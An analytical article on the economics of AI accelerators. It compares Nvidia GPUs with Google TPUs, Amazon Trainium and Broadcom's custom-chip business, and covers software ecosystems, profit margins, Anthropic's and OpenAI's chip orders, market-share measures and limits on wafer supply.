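智东西 reports that Amazon, too, will be able to link up to 1,152 Trainium4 chips closely enough to work as one system.

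### CUDA, XLA and who can use a TPU

CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, includes compilers and libraries of well-tuned kernels. Outside programmers have spent years writing code that depends on it, and a researcher with a new idea can usually find most of the necessary kernels already written. On a TPU, Google's XLA compiler takes the whole program, merges steps where it can, and plans how the chips will exchange data. Programmers who want more control write their own kernels in the Pallas language.

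The XLA approach can produce fast code but is less convenient. In the Gemma study, the compiler took three to eight minutes before the first training step and had to run again whenever the size of the data changed.

Skeptics argue that custom chips do well only for teams that can write such low-level code. Patel and colleagues largely agreed in late 2025. They wrote that TPUs were weaker "out of the box" than GPUs, but that this didn't matter to Anthropic, which employs former Google compiler experts. Outsiders also struggled to find out why their programs failed, because Google kept its TPU compiler and runtime closed and documented them poorly. Some teams at Meta used TPUs from 2020 to 2023, but the PyTorch software for them was awkward, few others adopted it, and Meta canceled its contracts.

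Work on individual kernels shows how much expert engineers contribute. TPUs are slow at sorting, which the standard software for mixture-of-experts models uses to group tokens. Google's engineers wrote a kernel that avoids the sorting and exchanges data during the calculation, and one of them reported that it ran three to four times as fast as the old ones. They also combined two data exchanges into one, which saved 80 microseconds per layer, or 4.6 milliseconds over the 58 layers of a DeepSeek model that use the exchange. A chatbot writing 100 tokens a second has only 10 milliseconds for each, unless it produces several at once. Few customers could find and fix such delays, and Ironwood's good results on Qwen took hundreds of hours of engineering.

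But only one team has to write each kernel. Google has put many of its kernels into vLLM, a free program for running language models, so other TPU users get the same speed without writing their own. Google has also developed TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device. Ibarra and colleagues expect vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, to support new models on TPUs almost as soon as the models come out, as both programs already do on Nvidia GPUs.

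Amazon has made the same change. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, spent a couple of weeks training models on Trainium3 with its new PyTorch software. They liked the software but ran into a few bugs, and called it "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". They also report that Amazon's programmers are progressing quickly with help from AI coding agents. If agents can write good kernels, customers will need fewer specialists of their own.

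Chen and Patel explain that the objection is stronger for research than for running finished models, because researchers try many new model designs, and each may need operations for which nobody has written a good kernel. The objection is already weak for a service that runs one popular model for months, because the service needs a small set of kernels and the chip's maker has a strong reason to write them.

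More customers without compiler teams are now trying custom chips. In November, Vahdat (2026) wrote in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that TPUs had nearly 100 customers, including retailers, trading firms and universities. Kishnani and colleagues ran Gemma on TPUs with a ready-made vLLM package, but first had to work around several restrictions. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 chips to outside buyers in 2027. Those buyers will have to run the chips in their own data centers, without Amazon's cloud engineers to keep the systems working.

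## Who keeps the profit, and what that means for Nvidia

Nvidia makes a gross profit of about $23,600 on a B200 sold for $30,000, according to Epoch AI's cost estimate. Google pays Broadcom, its design partner, an estimated $12,000 for an Ironwood TPU, which saves it $18,000 compared with buying a B200. About $5,000 of the TPU's price goes to the firms that make it, and Broadcom keeps about $7,000 as gross profit. So most of the profit Nvidia loses goes to Google, and a smaller part goes to Broadcom. Google has to pay its chip architects and compiler engineers out of its saving, and it passes some of the rest on to customers who rent TPUs.

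### Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers

| Company | Latest reported quarter | Revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August–October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion |
| TSMC | July–September 2026 | $46.7 billion | about $24 billion |
| Broadcom | May–July 2026 | $29.6 billion | $13.1 billion |

Nvidia earned more profit than TSMC and Broadcom combined, even though TSMC makes the main dies for both Nvidia's and Broadcom's AI chips. The totals for TSMC and Broadcom also include phone chips and business software, so their profit from AI is smaller still. TSMC could take more of the money by raising its prices, but so far it has chosen not to raise them much. It also has little reason to care whether GPUs or custom chips win, since it gets paid for the wafers either way.

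Memory makers are in a similar position and have been quicker to raise prices. In August, Nvidia's managers warned that memory costs would reduce margins, according to S&P Global (2026). In November, the company forecast a gross margin of 71–72% for the next quarter, down from 74.8%. On forecast revenue of $130 billion, that drop would reduce gross profit by about $4.3 billion. Memory makers may not receive all of that, because a new product like Rubin often costs more to make at first.

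The forecast quarter has an extra week, which hides how much the lower margin reduces profit. If operating expenses are about $11 billion, the figure secwatch.observer gives, Nvidia's operating profit would rise from $77.5 billion to about $82 billion. Per week, however, operating profit would fall by 2% even though revenue would rise by 4%.

Nvidia's customers are paying for the memory shortage too. Futurum's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that some had been told of AI server price increases above 15%. Switching to custom chips doesn't avoid the problem. Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said in September that the growing amount of memory in its accelerators was lowering gross margin. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* says Broadcom doesn't supply memory to customers, but Thuener's explanation makes sense only if Broadcom's prices include at least some of the HBM.

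### What Broadcom earns from custom chips

In the quarter that ended on August 2, Broadcom sold $16.7 billion of AI chips, 221% more than a year earlier. Custom accelerators made up 73% of that, or about $12.2 billion, according to the earnings-call transcript published by StatementDog. Networking chips brought in the other $4.5 billion. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion in AI chip sales for the following quarter.

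Three months earlier, networking had made up almost 40% of $10.8 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Sales of accelerators therefore nearly doubled in one quarter, from about $6.5 billion, while networking sales hardly changed. Over the same period, the gross margin on all of Broadcom's chips fell from about 70% to about 67%. (Thuener first gave the second figure as 76% and corrected it later in the call.)

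Those numbers give a better estimate of the margin on accelerators than Broadcom's company-wide results do. Broadcom's chip revenue rose by about $5.8 billion and its gross profit on chips by about $3.5 billion, so the added sales had a margin of roughly 60%. Nearly all of those sales were accelerators, so if margins on Broadcom's other chips didn't change, the margin on accelerators was between 56% and 63%, allowing for rounding.

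Operating expenses, excluding items such as share-based pay, fell slightly during the quarter, so all the extra gross profit became operating profit. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin" because a lower gross margin on much larger sales still made the company much more money.

### Whether buyers can squeeze their design partners

One view is that design partners are teaching their customers to replace them. Google has reportedly taken over the compute die and the memory purchasing on one of its TPUs, and it has brought in MediaTek and Marvell alongside Broadcom. These steps leave Broadcom with less to mark up and give Google more suppliers it could move work to.

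Tan has acknowledged part of this. On the June call, he said that Broadcom would like to win every TPU design but expected "some diversity of sources" because Google's need for computing power was growing so fast. TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026) reports that analysts at the bank Macquarie took this as an admission that Broadcom was losing some of its share of TPU work. Tan didn't say that sales to Google would fall, and he said Google had committed to spend a very substantial sum.

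Investors were worried anyway, and by mid-July Broadcom's shares had fallen about 20% from their peak. Morgan Stanley thought the fear of MediaTek taking TPU business from Broadcom was overdone, according to TechNews' *博通從史高摔 2 成 大摩：聯發科搶食 TPU 疑慮過頭* (2026).

MediaTek's targets support Morgan Stanley's view. Liu (2026) reports in *MediaTek widens ASIC services as market share surges* that the company now aims for 15–20% of the custom-chip market in 2027. Insider Monkey's *MediaTek Wants 20% of Custom AI Chips* puts that market at $80 billion, so MediaTek would sell $12–16 billion. But Broadcom expects $115 billion of AI revenue in its 2027 fiscal year. If 70% of that comes from accelerators, Broadcom alone would fill the $80 billion market, so the market must be larger than estimated. MediaTek can therefore reach its sales target while Broadcom's sales keep growing.

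The opposing view is that buyers can't easily replace what the best partners have. In September, Tan cited Broadcom's SerDes, chip-to-chip links, packaging, and experience combining logic with memory. He also said the company had consistently taken TPUs from definition to production faster than anyone else, without respins. He called these advantages "very deep moats for any competitor to cross". Tan was talking about rival suppliers, but a buyer that moved to customer-owned tooling would have to replace the same circuits and experience.

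As an example, Tan said Broadcom was already shipping the TPU 8i, while MediaTek had not yet shipped the 8t, which was started earlier. His remark confirms which partner works on which chip; the earlier evidence came from leaks and analysts' reports. It is weaker evidence that Broadcom is the better partner, because Tan was describing a competitor and MediaTek's chip was not necessarily late. MediaTek had planned volume production for the last quarter of 2026.

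Speed is still worth a lot to Google. Analyst Stacy Rasgon calculated on the September call that Broadcom's forecasts imply revenue of $11–12 billion per gigawatt. A partner that charged 10% less would save Google about $1.15 billion on each gigawatt. If a gigawatt rents for $10 billion a year, as Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimates, a six-week delay would cancel the saving. *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year, creating upside for MediaTek* (Liu, 2026) cites industry observers who think Google's fast payback leaves its partners room to earn more.

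Broadcom's results so far fit this second view better, since it earns a margin of about 60% on fast-growing sales. But competition could still reduce that margin, because Broadcom and Google probably settled many of the terms for today's chips before MediaTek had shipped a TPU. Any reduction should appear in chips that ship in 2028 or later.

The pressure on the partner's profit will probably be uneven. Google can most easily take over buying memory and wafers, where the partner's percentage mark-up is reportedly low. Broadcom appears to earn far more on its own circuits and design work, which are the hardest parts to replace.

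### Anthropic's order for up to a million TPUs

Until recently, Google used most of its TPUs itself or rented them out through its cloud service. In October 2025, Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini, committed to as many as a million TPUs. This was the clearest sign that Google had become a large supplier to other AI companies, including direct competitors.

SemiAnalysis estimated that Broadcom would sell Anthropic 400,000 of the order's Ironwood chips in finished racks for about $10 billion, and that Google would rent it the other 600,000 for about $42 billion. Google pays for the hardware and data centers for the rented chips and earns a cloud provider's margin on them. Anthropic takes over those costs for the chips it buys, and its payment for them goes to Broadcom. Google presumably receives something for its design, but the terms are not public.

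The part about racks may be out of date. When an analyst asked in June whether Broadcom was selling racks or chips, Tan answered, "No rack. It's all chips." Either the plan changed or another firm now assembles the racks. Selling only chips keeps Broadcom's margin higher because it doesn't have to resell other companies' power supplies, cables and cooling equipment.

Anthropic's plans have since grown far beyond a million chips. Broadcom expects Anthropic to install 1 gigawatt of Ironwood chips in 2026, 5 gigawatts of the TPU 8i in 2027 and 10 more gigawatts in 2028. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, those 16 gigawatts would power about 8 million TPUs. Tan expects Anthropic to overtake Google as Broadcom's largest accelerator customer in 2027.

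That should make Broadcom less dependent on Google's orders, but not on Google's designs, because the chips Anthropic is buying are still TPUs. If Google gave the next generation's main inference chip to MediaTek, Broadcom could lose work from both customers. OpenAI's orders make Broadcom more independent of Google. Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeño, and expects OpenAI to install 1.3 gigawatts of it in 2027 and more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor in 2028.

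Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has enough cash to pay for all this in advance, so Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have set up a financing program for more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion, for 1 gigawatt at Anthropic, closed in June. Investors put up the money, and Broadcom may guarantee part of the equipment's future value. An analyst put Broadcom's maximum exposure on the first deal at about $29 billion, and Thuener didn't dispute the figure.

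If Broadcom's revenue from that gigawatt is $11–12 billion, it has promised to cover losses of up to two and a half times that amount. Thuener considers the risk low because the AI companies' profit outlook is strong and the hardware should hold its value. But if demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic would have trouble paying at the same time as used TPUs lost value.

### Whether a chip sold to outsiders is still custom

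Ironwood is still custom in the sense that Google designed it around its own models, compiler and data centers. Commercially, though, a TPU that Anthropic rents is a lot like an Nvidia GPU. Like Nvidia, Google sets the price, decides which customers get scarce chips, and has to support software written by outside developers.

Outside customers who buy TPUs also don't get the saving on profit margin that custom chips are supposed to provide, because Google's and Broadcom's estimated margins add up to about the same as Nvidia's. Anthropic can still save on the rest of the system, but Google gets the full benefit of the custom design only on the TPUs it uses itself.

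Google's own researchers can't use the TPUs that go to competitors. On the September call, analyst Vivek Arya pointed out that Google says it is short of computing power, and asked why Google wasn't taking more chips from Broadcom. Tan explained why he was financing Anthropic and OpenAI, but he didn't explain Google's decision. Google may earn more by renting out some of its chips than by using them itself, or its data centers may not be ready for more.

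So far, TPUs have only partly become a general-purpose product. They have nearly 100 customers, but Tan said in June that most demand still comes from a few developers of advanced models, not from "100,000 companies" buying accelerators directly. A chip made for three or four such developers can remain quite specialized because those developers all run similar models. Tan says Jalapeño can also run other companies' models.

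### How Nvidia has responded

Nvidia has avoided broad price cuts, which would sharply reduce its profit. Last quarter, it kept about $67 of every $100 in sales as operating profit. If it had sold the same products for 30% less, that $67 would have fallen to $37, a drop of 45%.

Nvidia has instead invested in its customers. Its equity investments focus on companies that make AI models, according to its *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary*. SemiAnalysis likens its investment in OpenAI to a discount of about 30% on the hardware OpenAI buys. If OpenAI spends $100 on Nvidia systems and Nvidia buys $30 of OpenAI shares, OpenAI pays a net $70 in cash. Nvidia still reports $100 of revenue at its usual margin, and other customers can't demand the same price.

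The trouble with calling this a discount is that OpenAI gives up something in return. If the shares are worth $30, OpenAI has paid the full price and raised money by selling part of itself. Only an overpayment for the shares would be a discount:

$$\text{discount}=\frac{\text{amount invested}-\text{value of the shares}}{\text{hardware purchases}}.$$

If Nvidia paid $30 for shares worth $24, the discount would be 6%. If the shares later tripled in value, OpenAI would have done better to borrow the money. A company that can't raise cash elsewhere may still value the investment as much as a lower price, because it can install more hardware sooner. The investment is therefore better described as financing than as a discount, and so are Broadcom's guarantees. Both suppliers are taking on some of their customers' risk to sell more chips.

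Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* cites American press reports that US securities regulators have begun an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. *The Wall Street Journal* could not determine exactly what the inquiry covers, so the reports are not evidence of a problem with these investments.

Nvidia is also trying to earn money from systems built around other companies' chips, including through NVLink Fusion, which Amazon plans to support in Trainium4. When Amazon uses a Trainium instead of a GPU, Nvidia loses the most profitable sale but may still sell the links and switches. But NVLink Fusion also makes it easier for Amazon to add custom chips to a data center full of GPUs.

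Broadcom is moving in the opposite direction. Charlie Kawwas, who runs its chip business, says even large AI companies that don't use its accelerators buy its Tomahawk 6 network switches. A newer switch, Tomahawk Ultra, connects accelerators over short distances, as NVLink does. Broadcom earns higher margins on networking than on TPUs, so it has good reason to sell to GPU owners.

Nvidia has also found customers that don't make their own chips. In its latest quarter, it sold $60.1 billion of data-center products to the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Sales to the second group grew by 195% in a year. Total data-center sales grew by 110%, which implies that sales to the largest cloud companies grew by about 71% and that their share of the total fell from 69% to 56%.

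This is roughly what would happen if custom chips were taking some of Nvidia's growth at Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. But smaller clouds often rent GPUs to the same large companies, so the figures can't show who ends up using the hardware. The 71% growth in sales also shows that these companies are buying custom chips in addition to GPUs, and not yet replacing GPUs with them.

### Market shares by revenue, units and computing power

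Nvidia's market share depends heavily on what is counted, as a comparison with Broadcom's custom chips shows. Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share at about 70% in May 2026.

| August–October 2026 | Nvidia | Broadcom's custom chips | Nvidia's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $107.6 billion | $15.8 billion (forecast) | 87% |
| Units | 2.1 million GPUs (estimated) | 0.8 million TPUs (estimated) | 73% |
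| Peak FP8 computing power (zettaflops) | 13.8 (estimated) | 3.7 (estimated) | 79% |

Nvidia's revenue is the only disclosed result in this table. Broadcom's revenue is 73% of its forecast for AI chips, and the number of TPUs is Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter. Nvidia doesn't publish how many GPUs it sells, so the GPU count is an estimate that assumes it received $20 billion for Rubin systems at $80,000 per GPU and the rest for Blackwell systems at $46,500 per GPU. A zettaflop is a million petaflops, and the last row treats all the TPUs as Ironwoods.

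Nvidia's share is largest when measured by revenue, because its prices include a higher margin. Its data-center revenue also includes processors, switches and cables, while the figure for Broadcom leaves out networking. Counting units favors custom chips, since a small accelerator counts as much as a Rubin GPU, which has almost four times Ironwood's peak computing power. Measuring by computing power corrects for that, but peak figures overstate what chips do in practice. The table leaves out AMD, Huawei and Amazon's Trainium, so Nvidia's share of the whole market must be lower on all three measures.

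Revenue is the most useful of the three measures for judging who earns the profit, while computing power is better for judging whose chips do the work. A shift to custom chips will always look smaller in revenue, because a buyer that replaces a $30,000 GPU with a $12,000 TPU shrinks the market in dollars.

Nvidia can also lose share for years and keep growing. Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that it expected revenue to grow by about 70% in its 2028 fiscal year, which starts in early 2027, and that supply was limiting growth. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double over roughly the same period. If both forecasts are right, Broadcom's share of the two companies' AI sales, including networking, would rise only from about 17% to 19%. Nvidia would add more than $239 billion in yearly revenue, over twice the AI revenue Broadcom forecasts for fiscal 2027.

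### Whether easier chip design weakens Nvidia

AI tools are making chips cheaper to design, and some people conclude that many more companies will design their own and stop buying from Nvidia. If the cost of a design fell from $500 million to $100 million, a company saving $5,000 per chip would break even at 20,000 chips instead of 100,000. Dozens of companies that now buy GPUs could then consider designing their own chips.

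They would still need wafers. If each chip has two large dies and a wafer yields 36 good ones, 20,000 chips take about 1,100 wafers. TSMC might find that many for one new customer. A hundred such customers would need about 110,000 N3 wafers, as many as two gigawatts of Rubin chips require. TSMC is already turning away orders from much larger companies.

While supply is fixed, making a new chip means making fewer of other chips. Those are unlikely to be Nvidia's, because Nvidia committed to its wafers early and SemiAnalysis expects it to have more than 70% of N3 capacity by 2027. New designs would mostly compete with TPUs, Trainium and each other for the rest. Easier design could therefore increase the number of custom chip designs without increasing their combined share of supply.

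Better design tools can help custom-chip companies get more computing power from the wafers they have. If Nvidia has 70% of the wafers and its rivals start with the same computing power per wafer, a 20% increase in the rivals' computing power per wafer would raise their share of the total from 30% to 34%. But Nvidia can use the same tools, and if it improved its chips equally, the shares wouldn't change.

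A buyer can also gain bargaining power before it has made a single chip by threatening to switch to its own design, but only if Nvidia believes it can get the chip manufactured. Google can now make that threat credibly. DIGITIMES's *TPU成雲端AI晶片市場二把手 聯發科拚上位ASIC獨家供應商* (2026) cites supply-chain sources as saying that TPU orders had made Google a regular among suppliers' three largest customers. A company designing its first chip can't make the same threat unless its design partner has wafers to offer.

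If software can do most of the layout, a design firm that mainly sells engineers' time will have to charge less. Broadcom says it has secured enough wafers, substrates and memory for its forecasts through fiscal 2028. Cheaper design makes that supply more valuable because more customers will want it. In June, an analyst asked whether Broadcom could get extra wafers and memory, as competitors had by spending billions. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said that supply was "not just about dropping money", though he added that money does work.

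The shared foundry protects Nvidia only while wafers are scarce. TSMC's new N3 factories should reach full output in 2028 or 2029, and Samsung and Intel may have won more customers by then. Buyers could get as many custom chips as they wanted, and Nvidia would then have to justify its margin with better performance and software. AI agents that write good kernels would also weaken its software advantage. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments, which now keep chips away from its rivals, would become a burden if customers no longer wanted that many GPUs at today's prices.
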